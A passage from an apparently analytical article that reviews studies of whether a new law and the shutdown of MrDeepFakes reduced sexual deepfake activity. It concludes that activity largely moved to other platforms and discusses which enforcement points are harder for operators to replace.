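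| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Yes |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for a sexual fake. The sites didn't become less active, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from one platform to another.

The size of the increase suggests that people leaving MrDeepFakes weren't its only cause. MrDeepFakes received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times that number, so people who moved there could account for only a small part of the rise, unless they posted far more often on the new site. The increase on Site A also began in March, before the vote and the closure. Better or cheaper AI tools could have increased sexual fakes on every site during those months without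 affecting other pornography, and the comparison couldn't separate that growth from displacement. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report both net growth and movement between sites.

The study also mainly tested the effect of expecting a law. Its data end in September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour removal rule, and the researchers found no evidence that the three sites were removing fakes. The results show that passing a law and losing one large website didn't reduce activity elsewhere, but they don't cover what happens when a regulator enforces the law against the remaining sites.

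Other evidence is mixed. Medeiros and colleagues found that people who share models move to file-sharing services and private messaging apps after enforcement, and that many know about the new laws but aren't worried by them. But they cite Civitai's ban on models of real people as evidence that a host can act effectively.

A measure is more likely to shift the problem elsewhere when operators can easily replace what it removes. An operator can replace a deleted username in minutes, but may need longer to replace a good upstream provider or a payment route that customers trust. This favours acting against several parts of a service together, as Ding and colleagues recommend, but Telegram and developers need not wait for each other to act.
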